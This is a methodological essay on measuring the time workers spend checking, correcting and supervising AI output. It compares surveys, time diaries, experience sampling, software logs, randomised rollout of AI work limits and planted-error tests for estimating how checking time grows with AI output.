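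Heavy users are therefore more likely both to spend time on AI's output frequently and to pass on work they don't understand. This is consistent with checking time growing with output but more slowly, though it doesn't establish that, because neither row measures hours. Suppose "frequently" means at least three hours a week. If everyone in a group went from 2.9 hours to 3.1, the share who botsit frequently would jump from 0 to 100 percent, and it would stay at 100 percent if they then went from 3.1 hours to 30.

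The grouping is another problem, because time spent checking AI output counts as working time that involves AI. Someone who checks more carefully therefore moves towards the heavy group without producing more. Light and heavy users are also different people with different jobs, so comparing them can't show what happens when one person's output grows.

The cleanup rows allow a rough calculation. If people who clean up daily do it five times a week, the other weekly cleaners do it once, and rarer cleanups are negligible, then light users average about 8 minutes a week and heavy users about 25. Heavy users spend 2.9 times as much time on cleanup and automate 3.8 times as large a share of their output with AI, so the elasticity of cleanup time with respect to the automated share is about 0.8. This covers only correcting, and some of the work people clean up comes from colleagues. The calculation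 also uses the automated share as a proxy for the volume of AI output, which understates heavy users' volume if they produce more work in total. The 0.8 figure is therefore at most a hint that correction time grows somewhat more slowly than AI output.

### Why weekly hours are hard to recall

Few workers keep a running total of the minutes they spend checking AI output. When asked for a weekly figure, they may recall one day and multiply by five. Suppose a worker spent 45 minutes checking a bad AI summary on Tuesday and 10 minutes checking on each of the other four days, for a total of 85 minutes. If she bases her answer on Tuesday, she will report 225 minutes, more than two and a half times the true figure.

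Time-use researchers have long compared the weekly working hours people report with the hours they record in time diaries, which rely less on memory. In American studies, people who claimed very long weeks tended to record shorter ones in their diaries, and the longer the claimed week, the larger the gap. People who claimed short weeks were closer to their diaries, and some had guessed too low. Part of this pattern is due to chance, since anyone who happens to guess much too high ends up among those who claimed the longest weeks.

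The same thing probably happens with checking. The 35 percent of Zapier's respondents who reported spending five hours or more a week on AI's mistakes will include many who guessed too high. The error may be larger than for working hours, because most people know roughly when they start and finish work but don't reread AI drafts on a schedule.

It is harder to say whether the average is too high or too low. Paul Leonardi, one of the researchers behind Glean's index, told the Miami Herald that most people don't realise how much time they spend working on the tools. If Leonardi is right, workers will tend to leave out the many small checks they make without thinking and overstate the few long ones. Surveys about low-quality output make this worse by directing attention to failures. Respondents asked about time spent "fixing" output have no reason to mention an hour spent confirming that a draft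 was correct.

### Wording and sponsors

Small changes in a question can produce very different answers. Axios reported in 2025 that 18 percent of AI users in the BetterUp and Stanford survey admitted to sending colleagues poor AI-generated content. Niederhoffer and colleagues later put the share at 53 percent, based on a question about how much of the AI-generated work people sent was unhelpful, low effort or low quality. Asking "how much" suggests that some of it was, and respondents can agree by choosing a very small amount, which may explain most of the difference.

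Figures can also change after the survey is over. Workday estimates in its report that each highly engaged employee loses 1.5 weeks a year, but says on its blog that every employee loses nearly two. It also writes in one place that 77 percent of a group of frequent users check AI output with more rigour than human work, and in another that they check it with "the same or more rigor". If most of them meant the same rigour, they may spend no more time checking AI output than they would a colleague's draft, and net verification time could be close to zero.

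Workday defined the group as people who both save a lot of time with AI and spend a lot of time fixing poor AI content. They do a lot of rework by definition, so their rework can't show that enthusiasm for AI or being young leads to more checking.

The sponsors tend to recommend what they sell. Hinds and colleagues blame much of the botsitting on AI tools that lack a company's context, and recommend platforms that supply it. Workday contrasts its own products with generic tools that leave customers to "fact-check every answer". BetterUp recommends building the right mindset and then describes its coaching platform. A company that sells a remedy benefits when savings look large and the time lost looks large and avoidable, and Glean and Workday present their results that way. These interests do not make the survey answers false, and several of the researchers work at universities.

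Online surveys increasingly receive answers that no person wrote. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) received 583 responses to a survey of developers who use coding agents and kept only 203. They removed 251 because the respondent finished a 20- to 30-minute questionnaire in under 13 minutes, and five because the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model. One of those five included an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". A survey with weaker screening could include many such answers in its weekly average.

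### Narrower questions

Suh and Oh (2026), economists at the Bank of Korea, reduced the problem of recall by asking about one task at a time. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, they surveyed a representative sample of 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Respondents gave their actual working hours, excluding breaks, chose their main tasks from a list for their occupation, and said how AI had changed the time each task took, for example 30 minutes less a day, five days a week.

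Those who had used AI in the previous week saved an average of 3.8 percent of their working time. That is about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, close to what the Census Bureau found and far below Glean's 11 hours. About half of the users reported almost no change. Differences in country, job and date matter, but asking for the time in small pieces probably also makes workers less likely to report a large total.

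Suh and Oh measured the net change in time, which includes checking, but did not measure checking separately. They could do so by adding one question about how long the worker spent checking and correcting AI output for each task. They already asked workers how much they produce compared with a level of 100 before AI. Asking both questions about the same task at two dates would come much closer to measuring a verification elasticity than anything in Glean's index. The output question would have to be about AI output specifically, since time saved and total output had almost no correlation (0.008).

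Other researchers ask people what they do instead of how many hours they spend. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), Google and the research arm of the Ad Council, a nonprofit that runs public-service advertising, surveyed 1,503 people in May 2025. The sample matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. About 75 percent of those who answered a question about checking said they check AI output at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other sources online.

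The 75 percent figure is consistent with Lockey and Gillespie's finding that 66 percent of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. If both figures applied to the same group, at least 41 percent of its members would check some output and rely on other output unchecked. Someone who checks one answer in twenty also checks "some of the time", so the 75 percent is the share of people who ever check and doesn't measure how much of the output they check.

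Surveys of AI users also miss people who avoid AI because checking its work would take too long. One respondent told Kelley and colleagues, "My job relies on fact, therefore I have little use for AI." That person spends no time on verification, but only because it seemed to require too much.

Comparisons between one person's answers are more reliable than estimates of hours, because a respondent who exaggerates will tend to do so in both answers. *Plausible Is Not Enough* asked 239 code reviewers matched questions about pull requests by humans and by AI. Reviewers ranked "running the code" higher among time-consuming activities for AI pull requests, and 61.1 percent said they need more evidence before they approve AI-written code. The share who would accept their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence rose from 28.5 percent for human-written code to 55.2 percent for AI-written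 code, while fewer would rely on test coverage. The answers suggest that reviewers believe AI code needs more checking time, but not how much more or whether they find that time when busy.

Wu and colleagues' survey shows that developers' answers about code review may not fully describe how they check an agent's work. Wu and colleagues asked developers about reviewing an agent's code and about approving its actions, such as running a command or reading a file. Among those who said they carefully review most or all of the code, 61 percent often approve at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices did this more often than those who didn't. A command can delete data or expose a password without changing any code, so a line-by-line review of the finished work may not reveal it.

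Most of the developers also said that agents had lightened their workload, but many found supervising the agents mentally demanding. A survey that asked only for hours saved would record these people as having an easier job.

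## Diaries and experience sampling

In a time diary, workers report what they did during a single day, and in experience sampling they report what they are doing at a single moment. A worker may remember what she did this morning, and she knows what she is doing now, even if she can't say how many hours she spent checking AI output last week. Researchers add up the answers, so workers don't have to estimate a weekly total from memory.

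### From a diary to minutes

In a time diary, a worker divides the day into episodes, starting a new one whenever her main activity changes. For each episode, she records when it began and ended, her main activity, and anything else she was doing at the same time. The episodes can't overlap, so the minutes add up to the length of the day. A researcher then gives each episode a code such as "checking AI output", adds up the minutes under each code, and averages over workers and days.

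The analyst at the housing charity might have written this about her afternoon:

| Time | Main activity | Also doing |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00–1:10 | Wrote instructions for the AI agent | |
| 1:10–1:40 | Answered email | Watched the agent |
| 1:40–2:25 | Checked and fixed the AI report | |

She actually spent 30 minutes checking, 15 correcting and 5 supervising. Her diary shows 45 minutes for checking and correcting together, which is the right total, but not how much time went to each. The researcher would get zero minutes of supervising by counting only main activities, and 30 by counting everything in the last column in full.

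Some workers are too busy to keep a diary during the day. *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004) describes the day reconstruction method, in which people recall the previous day step by step, following procedures meant to reduce memory errors. The answers of 909 employed women corresponded closely to established results from experience sampling. This suggests that the method captures the main events of a day, but a glance at an AI answer is easier to forget than a meeting. Cobb and Gross, in *Assessing Users' Momentary Experience with the Experience Sampling Method*, note that next-day questions should disturb people less than prompts during work.

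People who use AI all day may also let it write their diaries. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), an eight-day diary experiment about learning with AI, reviewed entries daily and had safeguards against AI-generated ones. An invented entry could look plausible because its minutes would still add up.

### From random prompts to hours

In experience sampling, software might divide an eight-hour day into five blocks of 96 minutes and pick a random minute in each. At that minute, the worker's phone or computer displays a question about what she is doing. Every working minute has the same chance of selection, so someone who spends 6 percent of her working time checking AI output will be doing so at about 6 percent of the prompts. The estimate is

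hours of checking = share of answers that report checking × hours worked.

Suppose 200 workers each get 5 prompts a day for 10 working days, and they answer 80 percent of the 10,000 prompts. If they report checking AI output in 480 of the 8,000 answers, checking takes an estimated 6 percent of their working time, or 2.4 hours of a 40-hour week.

If the answers were independent of each other, the standard error of the share would be √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 8,000), or 0.27 percentage points. But they aren't independent, because a worker whose job is full of AI drafts will report checking again and again. This clustering multiplies the variance by

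1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of answers per worker and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same worker. With 40 answers each and a ρ of 0.05, the variance roughly triples, and the standard error rises to 0.46 points. The 95 percent margin of error is about twice that, or 0.9 points. The estimate is therefore 2.4 hours a week, plus or minus about 0.4.

The formula also shows that extra money is better spent on more workers than on more prompts per worker. Doubling the number of workers would reduce the margin from 0.36 to 0.25 hours, while doubling the number of prompts per worker would reduce it only to 0.33, because the extra prompts mostly add information about people who have already answered 40 times.

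Even with 40 answers from one person, a researcher learns little about that person. Someone who spends 6 percent of her time checking has an 8 percent chance of never reporting it (0.94^40 ≈ 0.08). So an employer couldn't use these data to find out which workers skip their checks, which may make workers more willing to answer honestly.

### What daily studies of AI use have recorded

In *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) report an early randomised trial of GitHub Copilot at a large software company. In the summer of 2023, they assigned engineers who were new to Copilot either to use it for three weeks or to go without. Engineers who already used it formed a third group. At the end of each working day, they messaged all participants, asking them to rate their productivity and energy from 1 to 5 and describe their day. Those with access to Copilot also described how they had used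 AI.

The 1,235 diaries contain complaints about checking but don't record how many minutes it took. One engineer found errors "harder to quickly find" in code that was already written than in code they were writing themselves. Others felt that having to validate the code cancelled out the time it saved. Participants submitted an average of 8.4 diaries each over the three weeks, covering a little over half of the working days, so the missing days could matter even if the form had asked for minutes.

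*The dark side of employee-generative AI collaboration in the workplace* (Hai, Long and colleagues, 2025) reports on 229 hotel and tourism employees in southern China, who answered one survey between 15:00 and 16:00 and another between 17:30 and 18:30 on each of five working days. The study is described as "experience sampling", but it didn't use random prompts. Employees rated statements such as "Today at work, GenAI participated in my problem-solving process" on a seven-point scale from "never" to "all the time". These ratings can't be converted into hours, and the share of afternoons on which someone used AI doesn't show what share of their working time they spent using it.

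Hai and colleagues asked employees about cutting corners, which might include skipping checks. On days when employees worked more with AI, they felt more disconnected from their work, and on days when they felt more disconnected, they reported cutting more corners. The combined effect was small. On seven-point scales, a one-point higher rating for AI use went with a 0.04-point higher rating for cutting corners through feeling disconnected. All the ratings came from the same people on the same days, so a bad day could have influenced every answer.

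Their data can also help plan a study of checking. About 70 percent of the variation in AI use was between people, and 30 percent was from day to day within the same person. If checking differs between people to a similar degree, ρ could be higher than 0.05, although answers about single moments vary more than ratings of a whole day. A ρ of 0.15 would raise the margin of error in the example from 0.4 hours to about 0.5.

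Two other daily studies measured how much people used AI and how they felt about it. *Examining the Impact of Daily AI-Supported Work on Employee Outcomes* (2026) followed 173 people in the United States for 10 days. On days with more AI-supported work, they were more likely to see that work as a welcome challenge, but also as a hindrance. Seeing it as a hindrance was associated with worry about losing their jobs. In *Using Augmentation-Based AI Tool at Work*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that people who used AI often during a day gained more knowledge but also felt more overloaded with information. Checking AI output may have contributed to the overload, but frequency of use doesn't show how long anyone spent checking.

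Britain's Department for Business and Trade asked about checking more directly in its pilot of Microsoft 365 Copilot. It gave staff 1,000 licences in late 2024 and asked them to keep a diary for one week in November. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) analyses 300 diaries, a response rate of 32 percent, covering 1,424 tasks. For each task, staff recorded how many hours it took with Copilot and estimated how many it would have taken without. They also answered whether they had quality-assured the output and how the time this took compared with doing the task without Copilot.

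Quality assurance took less time with Copilot in 51 percent of email-writing tasks and 48 percent of tasks involving meeting transcripts or summaries. It took more time in 30 percent of tasks involving slides and 29 percent of those involving code review, though the latter is only 5 of 17 tasks. These answers show whether net verification time rose or fell, but not by how much or why. The results by task also combine people who did no quality assurance with people who found the comparison impossible, so they don't give a coverage rate.

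The department tested its diary figures by watching 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. The diaries showed an average saving of 2 hours per data analysis task, but the people observed using Copilot took 25 minutes, compared with 21 minutes for those without it, and did worse work. On slides, observed Copilot users were almost eight minutes faster. The department saw this as another conflict with the diaries, which showed no saving once time spent on unused outputs and unnecessary tasks was counted as a loss. Before that adjustment, the diaries also showed a saving, of 0.8 hours. With two or three people in each group, the test is too small to show how accurate the diaries were.

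| Study | When people answered | What they reported about AI | Checking minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler and colleagues | End of each day, three weeks | Whether and how they used it | No |
| Hai and colleagues | Two fixed times a day, five days | Ratings of AI's part in their work | No |
| *Examining the Impact of Daily AI-Supported Work on Employee Outcomes* | Daily, 10 days | Perceived AI-supported work and reactions to it | None reported |
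| Shao and colleagues | Daily | Frequency of use, knowledge gained, overload | None reported |
| Department for Business and Trade | For each task, one week | Total hours, whether they checked, more or less checking time | No |

None of these studies offers an estimate to compare with the 3.9 hours a week of checking and correcting in Glean's survey. This is understandable, since most of them set out to study feelings or time savings, but the Department for Business and Trade could have collected an estimate by adding one box to its form. *When AI works, employees worry*, a survey about how people stay mentally attached to tasks they have delegated to AI, also calls for diary studies and records of AI use.

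### Wording that separates the three parts

A prompt could ask, "What were you doing at the moment this message arrived?" and let the worker choose one answer.

| Answer the worker sees | How the researcher counts it |
|---|---|
| Finding out whether something an AI produced was right or good enough | Checking |
| Fixing something an AI produced, or telling the AI to fix it | Correcting |
| Watching an AI system work, or deciding whether to let it continue | Supervising |
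| Giving an AI system a new task, or changing what I wanted from it | Specifying |
| Checking or fixing work that a person did without AI | Ordinary review |
| Waiting for an AI system without watching it | Waiting |
| Doing other work | Other work |
| Not working | Outside working time |

The first answer avoids the word "checking" because some people would apply it only to a formal review. The answer should also exclude someone reading an AI summary just to learn what a document contains. People often read to learn and to judge at the same time, so a researcher should first try the question on a few workers and ask why they chose each answer. The Department for Business and Trade tested its new questions this way with four licence holders.

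To calculate net verification time, researchers need to ask how much time people spend checking work done without AI. If people spend 6 percent of their time checking AI output, but the share they spend checking other work has fallen from 10 percent to 5 percent since they started using AI, the net increase is only 1 percentage point.

A follow-up question should ask whether the worker or someone else used the AI, with "I don't know" as an option. Without it, the study would mix people checking their own AI drafts with people repairing a colleague's. Some workers won't realise that a report they are checking came from an AI, so their answers to the prompts will leave out that checking.

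For a diary, each episode that involved AI could have three boxes:

- Minutes spent finding out whether the AI's output was right or good enough
- Minutes spent fixing it or getting the AI to fix it
- Minutes spent watching the AI work

The boxes for entering time should state the unit clearly. The Department for Business and Trade asked for hours, but some people entered minutes. Someone who types 15 for a 15-minute task adds as many hours to the total as 60 people who correctly enter 0.25. Analysts removed the entries they could identify as mistakes, but a 2-minute task entered as 2 hours would look normal.

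### Short checks

Suppose a worker checks 20 AI answers a day for 30 seconds each. The checks take 10 minutes, or about 2 percent of an eight-hour day, but she is unlikely to record 20 half-minute episodes in a diary. If she is instead asked at random times what she is doing, about 2 percent of her responses should be that she is checking an answer, because she doesn't have to remember the episodes.

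Prompts can still miss short checks if a participant answers late. Suppose a prompt arrives while she is checking AI-generated work, but she only picks up her phone two minutes later, after returning to her email. If she reports what she is doing by then, her answer will leave out the check. Asking what she was doing "at the moment this message arrived" helps. The software should also record how long she took to answer, so that researchers can see whether participants report more checking when they answer quickly.

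Random prompts also don't show how long a check lasts. To measure that, the software could send a question after an event, such as the arrival of an AI draft. Suppose a worker receives 20 drafts a day and gets a question about a random five of them. If she says she checked four, for three minutes each, the estimates are 80 percent coverage and 48 minutes of checking a day. The 80 percent is a share of drafts, and treating it as a share of working time would wrongly give her 6.4 hours of checking in an eight-hour day.

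### Missed prompts in busy hours

People miss prompts when they are in meetings, driving or rushing to meet a deadline. Sonnentag, Neumer and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive Longitudinal Methods in Work and Organizational Psychology*, cite two reviews of nearly 500 studies each, in which participants answered an average of 77 and 79 percent of prompts. The true averages may be lower, because 30 to 50 percent of such studies don't report their response rates.

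A response rate of 80 percent is therefore normal, but the missing 20 percent can distort the estimate more than sampling error does. In the example, 6 percent of the answers reported checking. If the workers were checking during 12 percent of the prompts they missed, the true share is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 12 = 7.2 percent, or 2.9 hours a week, which is half an hour more than the estimate. If they were never checking when they missed a prompt, the true figure is 1.9 hours. Either is possible, since workers who miss prompts near a deadline may have many drafts to check or no time to check them.

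*Eavesdropping on Missing Data* (Sun, Rhemtulla and Vazire, 2021) looked for such differences by having 228 students wear audio recorders, which gave evidence of what they were doing when they didn't answer. Few employers or workers would accept that in an office. A simpler method is to ask workers at the end of the day why they missed a prompt and what they were doing, although this again relies partly on memory.

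Sonnentag and colleagues discuss several ways to reduce the damage, such as using statistical methods to fill in missing answers from the ones researchers have. This works if people miss prompts for reasons recorded in the data, such as the time of day, but fails if they miss them because they are struggling with a bad AI draft and this can't be inferred from their other answers. Sonnentag and colleagues warn that deleting people or days with missing answers also biases the results. Hai and colleagues kept only participants who had completed both surveys on at least three days, though this removed just 17 of 246 people.

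Getting more answers in the first place is better still. Studies that pay participants get higher response rates, but the size of the maximum payment makes no clear difference, and most of the evidence comes from students. Well-paid employees may prefer a personal summary of their results to money. In a study of checking, they should get it only at the end, because learning midway that they rarely check AI output could change their behavior for the rest of the study.

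Individual survey schedules can help when people work shifts or irregular hours. Sonnentag and colleagues also suggest sending surveys when they are convenient for the employee, but convenient timing suits a study of mood better than an estimate of time. If a worker asks for no prompts during her quiet hour in the morning, and that is when she reads AI drafts, the surveys will miss her checking. Prompts should arrive at random times within her working hours.

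### When the questions change the answers

Asking people five times a day about checking AI output may remind them to check it. Sonnentag and colleagues call such effects measurement reactivity and note that researchers rarely test for them. In the studies that did, people answered faster and their answers varied less over time, but evidence that the average answer changes is mixed.

Researchers can first test whether the prompts affect the results by comparing the estimate across the days of the study. If workers report checking at 8 percent of prompts in the first two days and 5 percent in the last two, the questions may have made them more careful at first. But workers may also have learned that answering "doing other work" is the quickest way to dismiss the prompt, especially if the other answers lead to more questions. Giving every answer the same number of follow-up questions removes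 that incentive.

Control days are a stronger test. Sonnentag and colleagues asked people about their planning in the morning but left out the planning questions on some days. They found some evidence that the questions changed what people did. In a study of AI-generated work, the prompts on control days could mention only "reviewing or correcting work", without saying whether a person or an AI had produced it. If people report more total reviewing on days with AI questions, the questions are probably increasing it. A question about AI on Monday may still affect reviewing on Tuesday, so it would be safer to switch the wording from week to week or give different wordings to different people.

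Shorter questionnaires reduce the burden on participants. Sonnentag and colleagues describe planned missingness, or leaving out some questions at random. A study could ask about the main activity every time but ask who used the AI in only a random third of the questionnaires. Having fewer answers to the second question would make its results less precise, but the random selection would keep them from being biased.

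Careless answers are a particular problem for rare activities. In one study that Sonnentag and colleagues cite, 26 percent of responses showed some form of carelessness or were unusually slow. If 10 percent of answers were random taps on one of the eight options above, each option would get 1.25 percent of all answers by accident. If people really spent 1 percent of their time supervising AI, the estimate would then be 0.9 + 1.25, or 2.15 percent, more than twice the true share. For an activity that takes up 6 percent of the time, the same taps would raise the estimate only to 6.65 percent. A few questions with an obvious right answer would help to identify people who aren't reading, but changing the order of the options wouldn't prevent the error.

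### Repeating the study as output grows

Estimating verification elasticity takes at least two measurements. Sonnentag and colleagues describe a suitable design, the measurement burst, in which people answer prompts intensively for a week or two, stop for several months and then do it again. They also mention a less demanding version that replaces the second burst with an ordinary survey, but that would compare data sampled in the moment with hours people recall later.

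Suppose the AI output of the 200 workers doubles between two bursts, their working hours stay the same, and the share of answers that report checking rises from 6 to 7.2 percent. The elasticity of checking time is then 0.26. If both bursts have 8,000 answers and the same clustering, and the researcher treats them as separate samples, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.56. The researcher could rule out that checking time grew as fast as output, but not that it stayed flat. With 400 workers, the interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.47. Using the same people in both bursts should narrow it further, since some of the differences between people would cancel out.

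## Combining the methods in one study

Prompting workers at random moments can measure checking time, but two rounds with 200 workers leave a wide margin of error around the elasticity. The prompts also don't show whether a shorter check catches as many errors. Software logs can narrow the margin because they cover every working day, and planted errors can measure how many errors a check catches. A study that combined these methods might follow 100 teams for nine months. Researchers would collect logs throughout, send prompts in selected weeks, and randomly assign the date when each team could start giving the AI more work.

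### From logged minutes to checking time

A review log counts the minutes in which a worker has an AI draft open and is scrolling, clicking or typing. In some of those minutes she is thinking about something else, and some of her checking happens outside them, for example when she phones a colleague about a figure. Random prompts can measure both errors:

checking time = a × logged minutes + b × other working minutes,

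where a is the share of prompts during logged minutes at which workers report checking AI output, and b is the same share for the rest of the working day.

Suppose workers have 30 logged minutes in a 480-minute day. If they are attentive for 60 percent of those minutes and are checking during 1 percent of the other 450, they spend 0.60 × 30 + 0.01 × 450 = 22.5 minutes a day checking. The log alone would overstate checking time by a third, even though it misses the 4.5 minutes of checking outside the logged time. Estimating the time spent correcting and supervising requires separate percentages, which the same prompts can provide.

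Only about 6 percent of random prompts would arrive during logged minutes, so the software can send a quarter of the prompts during those minutes to get a better estimate of a. The analysis must then keep the two shares separate, because pooling all the answers would give logged minutes too much weight and put checking at about 16 percent of the day, or 76 minutes.

The researchers also have to repeat the calibration as output grows. Suppose AI output doubles and logged minutes rise from 30 to 45, but the attentive share falls from 60 to 40 percent. Logged minutes alone give an elasticity of 0.58, but actual checking time stays at 18 minutes, so the true elasticity is zero. For the same reason, teams with extra AI work need a separate calibration from teams without it.

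*Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross-Tool Logs* (Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues, 2020) compared Google's logs from dozens of tools with one-day diaries by 25 engineers. For reviewing time, the agreement was 0.81 on PABAK, a scale from −1 to 1, almost as high as for email. But PABAK is twice the share of time on which the two records agree, minus 1, so logs can miss a rare activity entirely and still score high. If an engineer reviews for 30 minutes in an eight-hour day, a log that recorded no reviewing would agree with her diary 94 percent of the time and score 0.88. A study that calibrates logs against diaries should therefore also compare how many minutes of reviewing each one records.

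The time a tool measures depends heavily on which events it records. When Google began logging each time an engineer switched to or from the code review tool, measured review time rose by about two hours a week per engineer. *Fine-Grained Versus Coarse-Grained Data for Estimating Time-on-Task in Learning Programming* found only a weak to moderate correlation between two log-based measures of the time students spent on the same work.

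In *Accurate Estimation of Time-on-Task While Programming* (2023), Hart, Warren and colleagues calibrated activity logs by asking students during programming assignments whether they were working. They concluded that five minutes without activity was a reasonable cut-off for treating a student as disengaged. After a pause of that length, the chance that a student has disengaged is about 50 percent, according to *On the Opportunities of Large Language Models for Programming Process Data* (2024). People reading an AI draft type less than students writing a program, so a study of verification time would need to find its own cut-off.

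Researchers should use the prompts to ask workers what they are doing, not how absorbed they are. In *Using Logs Data to Identify When Software Engineers Experience Flow*, Brown, D'Angelo and colleagues (2023) found that engineers described nearly identical log patterns as "in flow" or "not in flow", depending on how they felt about the work afterwards.

### Counting what the AI produced

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) found that studies of AI coding tools define their time measures so differently that researchers can usually compare only the direction of the results. Studies can also measure output in different units. If AI reports grow from 10 pages with 40 claims to 20 pages with 50 claims, and checking time rises by 20 percent, the elasticity of checking time with respect to output is 0.26 measured by pages and 0.82 measured by claims. The researchers should therefore choose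 the unit of output before they see the data.

| Unit | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | Quick counts of text | Padding raises output |
| Claims | Reports and summaries | Someone has to split the text into claims |
| Changed lines | Code | Renaming one variable can change hundreds of lines |
| Tasks | Mixed work | People may give a better AI larger tasks |

Claims and changed lines are the best main units, because they come closest to counting the things that could be wrong. Tasks are a useful second unit. Rejected drafts should count too, since the worker spent time reading them.

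The study also needs a rule for counting revised drafts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports that developers felt they had to review all the code again each time an agent fixed something. If the study counts only the lines that changed in the new version, this repeated reading will correctly appear as more checking time per line.

The AI tool should record its output as it produces it, because it is hard to work out later who wrote what. *CodeWatcher* (Basha, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) matched finished code with a log of insertions to label each line as AI-written, AI-written but modified, or human-written. In a test with three developers, the labels had a precision of 77 percent but a recall of only 41.5 percent, meaning the method missed many of the lines it should have identified. *Evolving with AI* (2026) used logs that show when developers bring in code from outside,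 but not whether it came from an AI or a website.

A log that always misses half of the AI's output does not affect the elasticity, because halving every count leaves the percentage changes the same. Errors that vary, such as missing half of the output one week and a tenth of it the next, do distort the elasticity.

### Estimating the pace

With checking time and output for each worker and week, the researchers can fit the equation

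log(checking time) = worker effect + week effect + elasticity × log(AI output) + error.

The worker effect removes lasting differences between people, such as how careful they are. The week effect removes changes that affect everyone at once, such as a holiday or a new model. The elasticity is then estimated from how much a worker's checking time rises in weeks when her AI output rises more than her colleagues' does.

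Random errors in the output count push this estimate towards zero. The equation treats a miscounted week as a real change in output, and checking time doesn't respond to a change that never happened. In the simplest case,

estimated elasticity = true elasticity × real variance ÷ (real variance + error variance),

where both variances refer to the logarithm of output. If the real variance is 0.45 and the error variance 0.03, a true elasticity of 0.80 becomes 0.75. But most of the real variance may consist of lasting differences between workers, which the worker effects remove. If only 0.09 of it is left, the same counting errors reduce the estimate to 0.60. Someone could then conclude that checking lags well behind output when a large part of the gap comes from bad counting.

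Averaging over longer periods usually reduces the effect of random errors, and so does using a second count with unrelated errors. Researchers can use the second count to predict the first, then put the prediction into the equation in place of the first count. This removes the random errors that the two counts don't share.

By contrast, errors that affect both checking and output push the estimate towards 1. For example, if a worker spends a week on a laptop without the logging software, both her output and her checking appear to fall. *Mind the Gap* (2020) reduced this problem at Microsoft by combining records from developers' desktops and laptops.

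Weeks without any checking are another difficulty, because zero has no logarithm. Poisson regression can include these weeks and still estimates an elasticity. Lijo recommends it for comparing total hours, which can give a different answer from the usual regression on logarithms. For example, the 19 percent slowdown in METR's first trial is 24 percent when measured in total hours. Using four-week periods instead of single weeks would also leave fewer zeros, and it would keep most Friday drafts in the same period as their Monday checks.

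### Randomly timed access

Even with perfect counts, the equation's estimate can reflect how much spare time a worker has rather than how her checking time responds to output. A worker might generate 10 drafts and check them for 30 minutes in a busy week, then generate 20 drafts and check them for an hour in a quiet one. Her estimated elasticity would be 1. But if her manager doubled the number of drafts in a busy week, she might still have only 30 minutes for checking, and in that case the elasticity would be 0.

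The study therefore needs to raise output for a reason unrelated to how busy people are. It could start with a limit on how much AI work each team may request, then raise the limit for teams at randomly chosen dates. The elasticity is

effect of the higher limit on log checking time ÷ effect of the higher limit on log output.

If the higher limit raises output by 60 percent and checking time by 15 percent, the elasticity is 0.14/0.47, or about 0.30. This approach also avoids the bias from random counting errors, because the draw is unrelated to them.

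Every team should use the same AI model before and after the change, because a better model might produce more output and need less checking, and the ratio would mix the two effects. The logs should cover all of a team's work, since METR's developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Assigning limits to whole teams instead of individuals makes workers with the lower limit less likely to receive extra AI drafts from colleagues with the higher one.

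Staggered dates let every team have the higher limit eventually, which makes the wait easier to accept. The researchers should compare teams that have just received the higher limit with teams that are still waiting. Teams that got it months ago are a poor comparison, because their checking may still be changing as they get used to the extra work.

The number of teams matters more than the number of drafts. If changes in the log of checking time have a standard deviation of 0.4 between teams, comparing 20 teams that have the higher limit with 20 that don't gives a 95 percent margin of about 0.53 around the elasticity. With 50 teams in each group, the margin is about 0.33, enough to distinguish an elasticity of 0.3 from 1 but not from 0.5. The analysis also has to allow for repeated observations of the same people. In Lijo's simulations with 16 workers, 95 percent intervals contained the true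 effect only 88 percent of the time when the method treated tasks as independent.

### What a minute of checking catches

An elasticity of 0.3 could mean faster checking or worse checking, and planting known errors in drafts can show which.

The researchers also need to know how error detection depends on review time. Ordinary work can't show this reliably because people tend to spend longer on difficult drafts. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) compared reviews of AI-made product advertisements. Reviewers who worked without AI hints for at least 4.1 minutes marked the product as wrong in 35 percent of scenes, while a majority of reviewers with hints did so in 65 percent. The extra minutes may not have helped much, or the hints may have led the other reviewers to mark too many scenes. Those reviewers accepted 75 percent of the hints about products, although only 46 percent matched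 the labels of people who hadn't seen the hints. Planted errors avoid this uncertainty because the researchers know where the errors are.

In a side experiment, the study could give reviewers 3, 6, 12 or 24 minutes at random. Lijo tried something similar with AI reviewers, which caught 0, 32, 48 and 100 percent of planted errors when they could look up 0, 1, 3 and 9 figures. For people, the study could fit Lijo's search formula with a ceiling added, such as

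share caught = 0.9 × (1 − e^(−minutes/5)).

With these illustrative values, 6 minutes catches 63 percent of errors, and the required checking time for an 80 percent standard is 11 minutes.

The main study can then compare time and detection before and after output grows.

| | Minutes per draft | Planted errors caught | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6 | 63% | |
| After, case 1 | 4 | 63% | People check faster |
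| After, case 2 | 4 | 50% | People check in the same way for less time |
| After, case 3 | 6 | 50% | People pay less attention |

The planted errors have to be equally hard to catch in both periods, which the researchers can arrange by drawing them at random from one collection. They should also track the AI's error rate, because reviewers who catch a smaller share of errors can still miss fewer of them if the AI makes fewer.

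Airports have run planted-error tests for years. Their software projects images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at one European airport. The images appeared in 2.9 percent of bags, and the screeners knew about the monitoring. Those who caught more projected items also caught more of the real ones that testers tried to smuggle through, so the results are informative about real performance. But screeners caught a larger share of the projected items than of the smuggled ones, so a study that plants errors in AI drafts should put more weight on changes in the detection rate than on the rate itself.

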